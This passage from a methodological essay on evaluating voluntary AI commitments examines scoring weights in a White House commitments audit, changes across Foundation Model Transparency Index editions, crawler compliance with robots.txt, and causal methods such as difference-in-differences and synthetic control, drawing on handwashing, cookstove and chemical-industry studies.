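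The three extra points belong to Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software. In the detailed scoring sheet, Palantir receives all three by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, but the text lists it among the eleven companies that scored zero. Its overall score also differs, at 36.7% in the text (11 of 30 points) and 46.7% in the detailed scores (14 of 30). The average of 53.3% includes the three default points. The abstract that the conference published in October 2025 gives an average of 52%.

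The finding still holds, since protecting weights is the lowest-scoring commitment on either figure. But the rule for handling companies to which a question doesn't apply changed one company's score by ten percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI and Google.

### Whose indicators count for more

Adding up 30 indicators gives each commitment a weight that depends on how many requests the White House put into it, not on any judgement of its importance. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of a company's score, while rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two and makes up 7%.

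The alternative is to average the indicators within each commitment first and then average the eight commitments, so that each one counts for an eighth. The auditors publish these figures too, and the change reverses the order of Google and Microsoft. The two companies have the same marks on three commitments and differ on five:

| Commitment | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
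| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **All 30 indicators, equal weight** | **76.7%** | **73.3%** |
| **All 8 commitments, equal weight** | **72%** | **74%** |

Google leads by one point on each of three commitments and Microsoft by one point on each of two, so Google scores higher if every point counts equally. Under the second scheme, a point counts for more in a commitment with fewer indicators. Google's three points are worth 1/7 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 0.73 of a commitment, and Microsoft's two are worth 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83, so Microsoft scores higher.

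No single weighting is correct. An evaluator who cares mostly about catastrophic misuse might reasonably give half the total to red-teaming and the protection of model weights. Evaluators can also choose the indicator weights openly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It allowed partial credit, so Anthropic got 75% for having something close to an executive risk officer, while three companies that mentioned a vaguely similar role got 25%. The scores measure what the documents promise, not whether the companies keep those promises. They were much harsher than the White House audit's, with a median of 18% and a high of 34%, for Anthropic. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future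 of Life Institute, covers more kinds of conduct with fewer indicators, 33 across six areas.

Choosing weights takes judgement, but readers can dispute the choice if the weights are explicit. With little extra work, evaluators can calculate the ranking under several defensible weighting schemes and claim only what holds under all of them. In the White House audit, OpenAI comes first and Apple last under both schemes, but Google's lead over Microsoft does not hold under both.

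### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The auditors modelled their method on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which two of them, Klyman and Bommasani, also work on. It scored ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which people build other products, on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as training data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers score each indicator independently, discuss any disagreement, and send the draft scores to the companies, which may contest them.

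The audit and the index use similar scoring methods, but a zero means something different in each. The index measures disclosure, so a company that says nothing about its training data should score zero. The audit uses disclosure only as a proxy for conduct, so a company's silence doesn't show how it behaved.

The index also has something that the audit lacks, which is repetition. It has appeared three times:

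| Edition | Developers | Source of the information | Average out of 100 | Scorers agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 85.2% |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies sent in reports | 58 | 85.3% |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies sent in reports; researchers compiled six | 40.69 | 89.4% |

The 2025 agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78, under the same assumption as for the audit. Agreement is probably this high partly because the index's researchers write their own indicators, with a definition, notes and an example of a satisfactory disclosure for each, while the auditors had to work with the White House's phrases.

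Almost everything about the measurement changed between editions of the index, so the rise and fall in average scores may not reflect a rise and fall in transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) still describes the latest drop as a reversal of earlier progress.

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators but gathered information differently. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked the companies for reports, in which they disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators each. This accounted for much of the rise from 37 to 58. Public information did increase, but because researchers had asked for it, the increase should not be compared with what the same companies might have volunteered.

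The questions also changed in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a clear but incomplete description of a model's capabilities, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier. Companies now need to name only their top five data sources, and they can earn some points by explaining that another firm holds the information. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, acknowledges the change of criteria when it reports the fall from 58 to 40, but its title does not.

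The index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI in 2025, and they averaged about 22. The nine companies that were already in the index in 2024 averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly eight points of the gap between 58 and 41. Participation affects scores too. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Some of that fall must reflect the missing report, but the totals don't show how much.

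Tracking individual disclosures gives better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and a change of indicators cannot explain that. When researchers have to update a scorecard's questions, they could also score companies on both the old and new lists for a year to show how much of a change in scores comes from the questions. One list requires 1,300 scores, so this would be a lot of extra work, though the researchers would only need to add the old questions they had dropped or altered.

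### One company, two scorecards

Six companies appear in both the audit and the 2025 index. If the two scorecards measure roughly the same quality, they should rank these companies in roughly the same order.

| Company | White House audit (documents to end of 2024) | Transparency index (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 46 |
| Google | 76.7% | 41 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 39 |
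| Meta | 66.7% | 31 |
| IBM | 53.3% | 95 |

The audit of the White House commitments and the index rank the six companies differently. OpenAI is first in the audit and fifth in the index, while IBM is last in the audit and first in the index, with the highest score in the index's history. A third of the index concerns data, computing power and other inputs, which the White House commitments don't cover, and IBM got every one of those points. OpenAI's low score on the index is therefore not evidence that it broke its promises. Because the rankings differ, a journalist who wants to call a company "responsible" can cite whichever one supports the claim.

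IBM's results are harder to explain on the subjects that both assessments cover. IBM scored zero in the audit for red-teaming, protecting weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. In the 2025 index it received full marks for disclosures about risk, which include outside evaluations, and for monitoring after release, which includes a bug bounty. IBM may have started these practices in 2025, or it may have had them for years and written them down when the researchers asked.

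The researchers might also have missed information in their first search. In 2025 they had an AI agent repeat the search for the six companies that sent no report. On average, the agent found additional relevant information on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company, and missed some of what the humans had found on eight. When companies saw their draft scores, they responded with corrections and new disclosures that raised the average score by almost ten points. An auditor who relies on her own search should expect some of her zeros to be wrong.

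Protection of model weights raises the same doubt for the industry as a whole. The audit found that eleven of sixteen companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of thirteen disclosed their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues attributed the improvement to new disclosures that the index had prompted. The two lists of companies overlap only partly, and the index has one question on the topic where the audit had three, so the figures are not a before-and-after comparison. But if Wan and colleagues are right about the cause, several companies scored zero in the audit only because nobody had asked them about their measures.

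## Finding out what organisations do: reports, surveys and direct observation

Asking companies what they do is cheap, but a company decides what to answer, just as it decides what to publish. An evaluator should therefore consider how far the organisation she is studying controls each kind of evidence. From the most control to the least, the main kinds are:

1. Public statements. The company chooses the subject, the wording and the date.
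2. Answers to questions. An outsider chooses the subject, but the company chooses whether to reply and who drafts the reply.
3. Interviews with staff. Employees can contradict the official account, as the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did. But the company can discourage them from talking, and each of them knows only part of what goes on.
4. Documents that outsiders inspect, such as release records. Staff usually wrote these for some other purpose, often before anyone planned an evaluation. The company still picks which ones to hand over.
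5. Traces that the conduct itself leaves, such as a visit recorded in somebody else's server log. The company can alter these only by behaving differently or by hiding who it is.

Who controls a source doesn't determine how accurate it is. A press release may be true, and a log may record something trivial precisely. Development researchers have been able to test how much the kind of evidence matters because they can often collect several kinds about the same household.

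### Soap and stoves

Washing hands with soap reduces diarrhoea among children, so many aid programmes promote it. To find out whether people do it, evaluators usually ask them or send someone to watch. In rural Bangladesh in 2007, Ram, Luby and colleagues also used bars of soap with motion sensors hidden inside (*Improving Measures of Handwashing Behavior*, 2010). Fieldworkers interviewed mothers in 100 households. They gave the soap to 50 of these households, left it for several days, and then watched for five hours.

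On average, the mothers said they had washed their hands with soap four times the day before, but their answers had almost no relation to how much a sensor showed the soap had moved (correlation 0.08). Some mismatch was inevitable, because the sensor didn't record who picked up the soap and the researchers had to average its count over the whole household. But the answers to the other handwashing questions didn't predict soap use either. Five mothers washed with soap before giving the interviewer a glass of water, and their households used less soap per person than the rest. Five is a very small sample, but washing in front of a guest seems a poor guide to washing on other days.

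The observers were also inaccurate, noting an average of 1.8 uses of soap during the same five hours, while the sensors recorded 6.3. The observers couldn't see everything from where they sat, and the sensors may have counted some movements unrelated to washing.

The sensors also showed that people behaved differently when an observer was present, an effect researchers call reactivity. *Is Structured Observation a Valid Technique to Measure Handwashing Behavior?*, by Ram, Halder and colleagues, reports that in 45 of the households the soap moved a median of 3.7 times in five hours without an observer and 5.0 times in the same hours with one, an increase of 35%. In 22% of households, the count at least doubled. Reactivity also varied with wealth and education, which makes comparisons between groups risky. If one group knows better than another what the observer hopes to see, it will look more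 hygienic even if it isn't.

Interviews have a similar problem. *Observe Before You Leap*, an article on studying health behaviour, says that people may give the answer they think society or the interviewer expects. It adds that being watched affects people's behaviour less as observation goes on. Ram and colleagues looked for this change by watching nine households on three consecutive days and found no significant change in soap use. But with so few households, they had only about a one in four chance of detecting a modest change, so the result is weak evidence either way.

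A larger study in the same country gives an idea of how much results can differ between methods. In *Observed hand cleanliness and other measures of handwashing behavior in rural Bangladesh* (Halder, Tronchet and colleagues, 2010), 47% of caregivers said they had washed both hands with soap the last time they defecated, and 51% did so when asked to demonstrate their usual practice. When fieldworkers watched, caregivers washed both hands with soap on 33% of occasions. This figure comes from only about 70 occasions, and given the soap sensor results, the rate with nobody watching was probably lower still.

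A study of cooking stoves illustrates a different error, mistaking an output for an outcome. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) examined an Indian charity that supplied subsidised stoves with chimneys, meant to cut indoor smoke. A public lottery decided the order in which 2,600 households would get one, and the researchers followed them for four years.

Households that received the new stove kept their old one and cooked on both. In the early years they cooked only 3.5 more meals a week (about a quarter of their meals) on an improved stove in good condition than households still waiting for theirs. By the third year the difference was 1.8 meals. The main cooks inhaled less smoke in the first year, but the effect then disappeared. People still said they were satisfied with the stoves. Hanna and colleagues note that if they had stopped the study after a year, they would have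 predicted lasting benefits.

This pattern is common. In a Rwandan trial, *Effects of a large-scale distribution of water filters*, fieldworkers initially found signs of recent use on the new stove in 89% of homes and on a traditional stove in 67%, so at least 55% of homes were using both. Yet researchers seldom check whether people use the stoves as intended. Only six of the 36 studies reviewed in *Improved stove interventions to reduce household air pollution* did so, and only one of those used sensors.

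A company can set up a safety review and still release some products without it, just as these households kept using their old stoves alongside the new ones. An evaluator should therefore ask what share of last year's releases went through the review, and ask again two years later.

### Asking the signatories

Journalists and campaign groups often check a pledge by writing to the companies that made it. The most systematic attempt concerns the AI Elections Accord, in which 27 companies made eight commitments in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in elections. A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the companies using what they had reported themselves.

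The companies had three opportunities to report. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's own website, which published progress updates that September. The Brennan Center sent its own enquiry in December, and 12 companies replied. More companies probably answered the senator because he could cause them more trouble than a research institute could. Emails published by the Brennan Center (2025) show that it sent its Amazon enquiry to the press office, so any reply would have been the press office's account of the company.

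The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average across the three rounds. The researchers rated each answer as showing that the company had met the commitment, had partly met it, or had not met it or not reported on it. The appendix explains that they took the companies' claims as truthful and did not check them against other evidence. Nearly two thirds of the lowest ratings went to companies that had filed no report, so most of the apparent failures were missing reports.

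The ratings reflect how much detail a company supplies, as Google's record on educating the public shows. In its website update, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the researchers judged the commitment partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google described election information panels and €25 million of spending, and they judged the same commitment met. The final scores used each company's best answer.

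This method works very well for one commitment, though. The signatories had promised to be transparent with the public about their efforts, so ignoring three invitations to describe them is enough evidence that a company has broken that promise or come close to it.

Specific questions would improve the rest. The social network X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation, which nobody could show to be false. If Warner had asked how many deceptive AI videos X labelled in October, X would have had to give a number, refuse, or lie about something a former employee might know.

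### What deployers say about themselves

Thousands of organisations use AI, far too many for letters and interviews, so evaluators of guidelines for deployers rely on surveys. In September 2024 the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as human oversight and testing. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the government's National AI Centre, is one of the most detailed surveys. It covered 418 people with influence over AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees, who filled in a 15-minute online questionnaire in April and May 2025.

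The survey is useful because it covers both principles and practices. Between 76% and 84% of respondents agreed with each of eight statements that their organisation follows Australia's AI ethics principles. But of the 45 specific practices listed, the most common, keeping full documentation of how an AI system was developed, was in place at 49% of organisations, and the least common, checking a vendor's claims about its AI, at 21%. The contrast is clearest where the two parts cover nearly the same thing. About 80% agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI systems or the results, but only 36% said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI decisions.

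Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) calls a "confidence-implementation gap" the survey's most significant discovery. The survey's figures do show a gap, but a smaller one than the summary reports. On human oversight, 58% of respondents rated their performance at eight or more out of ten, but only 23% had specific oversight measures in place, a gap of 35 points. The 23% refers to measures for self-learning or autonomous systems, which many organisations may not have. A larger group, 37%, had some way for a person to intervene in critical AI decisions, which would make the gap 21 points. For testing and monitoring, Fifth Quadrant reports a gap of 33 points, but its own percentages (54% and 56% confident, 34% and 31% with the practice in place) are only 20 to 25 points apart.

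The same people supplied both sets of figures, and nobody visited to check them. The survey therefore shows that people claim less when a question is concrete. This is useful for writing questionnaires, but it doesn't show that the lower figures are correct.

The overall index score, which averaged 43 out of 100, is harder to interpret. An organisation earns two points for each practice it has in place and one for each it plans. One that has none in place but says it plans them all would score 50, which is above the national average and enough for Fifth Quadrant to class it as "Implementing".

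Fifth Quadrant later turned the index into an online self-assessment, which nearly 250 organisations completed. Their average score was 44, close to the 2025 survey's 43. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* treats this match as a sign that the figure fairly describes the country. That interpretation is too generous, because the two groups differed a lot despite their similar averages. Only 28% of the survey's respondents had engaged their business leaders on responsible AI, compared with 53% of the self-assessors. Neither set of answers was checked, so the averages could both be too high.

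The self-assessors rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, while the survey's respondents gave themselves 7.4 on a similar question. The self-assessors were filling in the form to get a tailored report, and flattering answers would have made it less useful. Perhaps people are more honest when the result is for their own use, though organisations that seek out such a tool may simply be more self-critical.

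These answers will also be hard to track over time. In October 2025 the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended them to developers. Surveys based on the new text will be only partly comparable with those based on the old one.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

Outsiders have good evidence of how companies respond to robots.txt files, each of which is in effect a small voluntary guideline. A website's owner can add this file to tell crawlers, the programs that visit pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. AI developers use crawlers to collect training data, and chatbots use them to look things up. The file dates from 1994, and its format became an official internet standard in 2022, but as *terms.txt* (2026) points out, nothing enforces it. The site's server records every visit, and the crawler's operator cannot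 edit that record.

Most of the research that *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes measures the restrictions websites set, such as how many sites block crawlers. The best measurement of whether crawlers obey is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), by Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University. They studied 40 days of logs from 36 websites, which recorded visits from 130 crawlers that identified themselves. They also ran an experiment on one busy site, posting four versions of its robots.txt file for two weeks each. The original version, which served as the baseline, restricted almost nothing. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third barred them from all but one section of the site, and the fourth barred them from the whole site. At the university's request, the researchers exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search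 engines, from both bans.

The table gives the results for the main AI crawlers. The percentage for the 30-second wait is the share of gaps between requests that lasted long enough. The percentage for the bans is the share of requests that went to permitted pages or to robots.txt, which a crawler may always read.

| Crawler | Operator promised to obey? | 30-second wait | Partial ban | Total ban |
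|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Kim and colleagues recorded which operators had promised to respect robots.txt, so their data can be used to compare promises with behaviour. Of the 28 crawlers in their detailed results, AI and otherwise, 18 had operators that made the promise. Eleven of the 18 obeyed the total ban in more than 90% of their requests, and the other seven did so in 36% or less. Among the five crawlers whose operators had declined to promise, the highest rate was 38%. The promises were informative, but an evaluator who relied on public statements alone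 would have been wrong about seven of the 18 crawlers.

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules. Average compliance fell from 62% for the 30-second wait to 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the total ban. But many crawlers were already waiting that long before the request. Amazonbot's 97% compliance with the wait was not significantly different from its baseline, much like Ashdown, the imagined company that signed a pledge and carried on as before. GPTBot, however, slowed down significantly after the request. Crawlers that collect AI training data were an exception to the general conclusion, as they obeyed the total ban more often (77%) than the wait (56%).

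Some crawlers may break a new rule because they rely on an old copy of the file, even if their operators meant to follow the rule. During each of the bans, 15 of 47 crawlers never fetched the file. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week. Two weeks may be too short to test crawlers that check so rarely.

Disguise is a more serious problem, because operators choose the name their crawler gives. A scraper can pose as Googlebot, which many sites exempt from their rules. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which network each visit came from. If at least 90% of a crawler's visits came from one network, they suspected the few that came from elsewhere. They found possible impostors for 18 crawlers, but the suspect visits were few, such as 33 of Googlebot's 9,103. The university's security tools probably blocked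 other impostors before their visits were logged. Impostors can make an honest company look bad, because their visits are counted as its crawler's.

Crawlers that give no name are even harder to study. Only 42% of the visits in the data came from known crawlers. The rest came from people and from programs that looked like people, in unknown proportions. Headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are often used by scrapers, obeyed the total ban in about 1% of requests, and their names don't reveal who operates them. A developer could run a named crawler that follows every rule, collect the forbidden pages with an anonymous one, and still have a perfect record in this study. The compliance rates therefore apply only to crawlers that identify themselves, whose operators have the most reason to comply.

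### Promises that leave no trace

Even with robots.txt, a small change in the request can make it impossible for outsiders to observe compliance. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, has devised an extra line for the file that lets owners say whether they accept the use of their pages for search, AI answers or AI training. A server log shows that a crawler took a page, but not how the crawler's operator then used it, because that happens on the operator's own machines.

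Other AI promises vary in the same way:

| What the guideline asks | Trace it would leave | Who holds the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Leave closed pages alone | Visits in the server log | The website's owner |
| Mark AI-made images | The mark in each image | Anyone who makes an image with the product |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | The company's response to a report | The person who sent it |
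| Let outsiders test a model before release | Records of their sessions | The testers and the company |
| Keep some pages out of training | Lists of training data | The company |
| Protect model weights | Records of who had access | The company |
| Weigh social risks before a release | Minutes, if anyone took them | The company |

An evaluator can check the first three promises without the company's cooperation. She can generate 500 images and look for the marks, or ask researchers who have reported flaws how long they waited for an answer. If she doesn't announce these checks, the company can't change its behaviour for them, as the Bangladeshi households did when they were being observed.

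Care in internal decisions is very hard to observe. One manager may think hard about a risk before accepting it, while another signs the form without reading it. Both forms carry a signature, and the products may be identical. Minutes of the meeting would help, but managers who know that outsiders will read them can write more thoughtful minutes without thinking any harder. The evaluator's best sources are probably interviews with people who were in the room, including some who have since left the company.

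Issuers can make compliance easier to check by writing guidelines that require records, which a promise to "consider" social risks does not. For example, a guideline could require reviewers to record their objections in writing before each release and the approver to answer them. This may not make anyone more careful, but it produces dated documents that outside auditors can ask for.

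## Estimating what would have happened without the guideline

An evaluator can learn from dated records what signatories did, but not what the same companies would have done if they hadn't signed. Using companies that didn't sign as a comparison is the obvious substitute, but it can be badly misleading.

Of the twenty imagined signatories, fourteen (70%) let outsiders test their models, and ten (50%) would have done so without the guideline. Among twenty imagined developers that didn't sign, six (30%) allow outside testing. The gap between the two groups is 40 percentage points, but the guideline's effect on its signatories is only 20. The other 20 points are selection bias, which arises when signatories would have behaved differently from non-signatories even without the guideline.

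Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. Every company has two: Y₁ is its conduct if it signs, and Y₀ is its conduct if it doesn't. Nobody can observe both for the same company. If E[ ] means "the average of", S = 1 marks the signatories and S = 0 marks the others, then:

E[Y₁ | S=1] − E[Y₀ | S=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | S=1] + (E[Y₀ | S=1] − E[Y₀ | S=0])

observed gap = effect on signatories + selection bias

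70 − 30 = (70 − 50) + (50 − 30)

The equation always holds because the right-hand side subtracts and then adds back the same quantity, the signatories' average conduct without the guideline. This quantity, 50 in the example, is the one number the evaluator can't observe. If she could choose at random who signs, the two groups would be alike on average and the bias would average out to zero. Otherwise, she has to estimate this quantity.

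### Gaps in the White House audit

In the audit of the White House commitments, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. These gaps of 24 and 34 points do not by themselves show that signing early or joining the Forum raised a company's score.

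Neither gap can be attributed to the commitments, because all sixteen companies had signed them. The audit has no group of non-signatories from which to estimate Y₀. The July signatories had two more months to act and publish, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* doubts that this explains the gap, since both groups had over 15 months before scoring. It suggests that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be selection bias.

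The two gaps also compare nearly the same groups of companies, since six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Membership itself earns points, because one of the 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of the companies that met it did so by belonging to this one. That accounts for about three of the 34 points. Some of the rest could be a real effect of membership, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments. But large developers with big safety teams are probably also the most likely to join, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

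### Subtracting the trend

A better estimate uses scores from before the signing as well as after. Suppose an evaluator scores the same companies in both years:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Others | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Gap | 20 | 25 | +5 |

The gap between signatories and non-signatories is 25 points afterwards, but it was already 20 points before anyone signed. Signatories rose by 15 points, but non-signatories also rose by 10, perhaps because customers everywhere had started to ask about safety. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first and estimates the guideline's effect at 5 points (15 − 10).

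Difference-in-differences works even if the signatories were better than the others from the start. It requires parallel trends, meaning that without the guideline the signatories would have gained the same 10 points as everyone else and reached 70. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable if the two groups moved in step in the years before the signing. The assumption can still fail if, say, a scandal hits the signatories in the year they sign.

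Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. In the table, both groups improved by a quarter (60 × 1.25 = 75 and 40 × 1.25 = 50). If scores tend to grow in proportion to where they start, the signatories would have reached 75 anyway and the guideline had no effect. If instead points are harder to gain near the top of a 100-point scale, the signatories would have gained fewer than 10 points on their own, and the effect is larger than 5 points. The table is consistent with all of these assumptions, so an evaluator should say which one she expects to hold before she sees the results, and show how the estimate changes under the others.

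### Early movers and late signers

A late baseline can make the estimate too low, because some companies start changing before they sign. Suppose the signatories had been at 55 and rose to 60 while they negotiated the text, and the others stayed at 40. The right baseline for the signatories is then 55, and the estimate is 20 − 10 = 10, twice the estimate from a baseline of 60. Companies that hold back an improvement until the announcement make the estimate too high.

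When companies sign a guideline at different times, those that will sign next year make a good comparison for those that sign this year, because both groups are willing to sign. They stop being a good comparison once they have signed. Suppose a pledge raises each signatory's score by 4 points every year after it signs, and nothing else changes. A new signatory gains 4 points in its first year, but companies that signed earlier also gain 4 points that year. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the pledge caused all the improvement. A regression that pools all companies and dates can include this comparison without the evaluator noticing. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing new signatories only with companies that have not yet signed.

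The three waves of signatories to the White House commitments are little help in estimating what would have happened without them. Eight companies joined the first seven after only two months, and of the eventual signatories, only Apple had then yet to sign. The promise also changed, from covering models more powerful than the industry's current best in July to covering models more powerful than each company's own best in September. For a company some way behind the leaders, the July wording would have covered almost nothing it was about to build.

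### Copying

Spillover occurs when non-signatories copy signatories, which makes the comparison underestimate the guideline's effect. If half of the other companies' 10-point gain in the table came from imitation, they would have gained only 5 points without the guideline. The true effect on signatories would then be 15 − 5 = 10 points, but difference-in-differences estimates only 5. It also misses the 5 points that the guideline added at companies that never signed. The prospect of legislation can distort the comparison too, because a company that fears compulsory rules may improve whether or not it has signed.

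Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If customers who dislike restrictions move to the developers that refused to sign, those developers may relax their own rules, and the signatories will look better by comparison.

An evaluator can look for companies that are less exposed to the signatories, such as developers in another country or line of business. But these companies also resemble the signatories less, so their trends are less likely to be parallel.

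### Building a comparison for one company

Sometimes no single non-signatory resembles the signatory, but a mixture of several does. Synthetic control finds weights for the non-signatories so that their weighted average follows the signatory's path before the signing. The same weights then give an estimate of its path afterwards. In this invented example, a blend of two-thirds of company A and one-third of company B matches the signatory exactly for three years:

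| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory | 50 | 54 | 60 | 70 |
| Company A | 40 | 42 | 50 | 55 |
| Company B | 70 | 78 | 80 | 88 |
| ⅔ A + ⅓ B | 50 | 54 | 60 | 66 |

The estimated effect is 70 − 66, or 4 points. Neither A nor B would have been a good comparison alone, because A started 10 points lower and B started 20 points higher.

The method needs a long record, because a match over three years could easily be a coincidence. The weights normally can't be negative and must add up to one, so a weighted average can't match a company that scores higher than every company in the comparison group, as IBM did with 95 on the 2025 transparency index. AI scorecards don't yet provide a long enough record. Even the transparency index has only three editions, and the latest changed most of the questions.

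### Chemical plants

Environmental economists have had much better data, because American plants must report their toxic releases to the government. They have closely studied Responsible Care, a programme the US chemical industry's association set up in 1989 after the Bhopal gas disaster in India. The association required its members to take part. The programme's code asked them to keep reducing pollution, and each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. Before 2002 nobody outside the companies certified the results, and there were no penalties for failing. In these respects the programme closely resembled today's AI pledges.

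In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tracked air pollution per employee, weighted by each chemical's toxicity, at 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. During the 1990s it fell by 11.8% a year among participants in the self-regulation programme and by only 2.6% a year among the others. On its own, this comparison makes the programme look effective.

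The economists then corrected for the fact that firms had chosen whether to take part. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect the outcome. Firms join as a whole, but each plant pollutes separately. If local politicians in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes more attractive to Dow, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a participant too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect the air in Louisiana. Basing the comparison on membership that came about this way removes much of the effect of the firm's own choice.

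After this correction, participants' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to equivalent plants elsewhere. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher. A small subset of plants showed reductions that could be due to the programme, but a much larger subset showed increases.

The correction fails if Dow's engineers carry what they learn in New Jersey to Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey then affects the Louisiana plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for this. Firms with only one plant, about a quarter of the sample, have no other plants to use as instruments, so they analysed the full sample with other instruments, such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), uses a larger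 panel of 3,278 plants.

Selection bias can make a voluntary programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared regressions with and without a correction for selection, and concluded that firms that found pollution hard to reduce tended to join, perhaps to learn from the others. This was more common than the bias people usually suspect, in which the best-behaved firms sign up. Andrew King and Michael Lenox had earlier found, without correcting for selection, that participants cut pollution more slowly than other firms. When they did correct for it, they found no significant effect, though few plants in their data had changed membership status, and their measure of output was so noisy that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80. The raw gap between firms that sign an AI pledge and those that don't may therefore not be an upper limit on the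 pledge's effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study the chemical industry because nearly every firm in a more concentrated industry tends to adopt a code at the same time, which leaves no other firms to compare them with. Advanced AI has the same problem because it is more concentrated than the chemical industry.

A second American scheme, the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third, and then by half, from 1988 levels. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether it worked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found such pollution programmes quite effective, including a 1999 study of 33/50, and others that found them "ineffective at best".

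Part of the disagreement is about which facilities count as participants. A firm could join 33/50 while some of its facilities did nothing, and counting those facilities as participants would make any effect look smaller. Similarly, a company's research laboratory could follow an AI pledge that its advertising division ignores, and an evaluator who records one score per company would miss the difference.

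### Do treaties constrain or screen?

Political scientists have had the same argument about governments. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these countries mostly kept their promise. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Von Stein asked whether they would have done so without making it. She tried to control for the reasons countries sign, including ones that can't be observed directly, and found that the promise itself had little effect on their behaviour.

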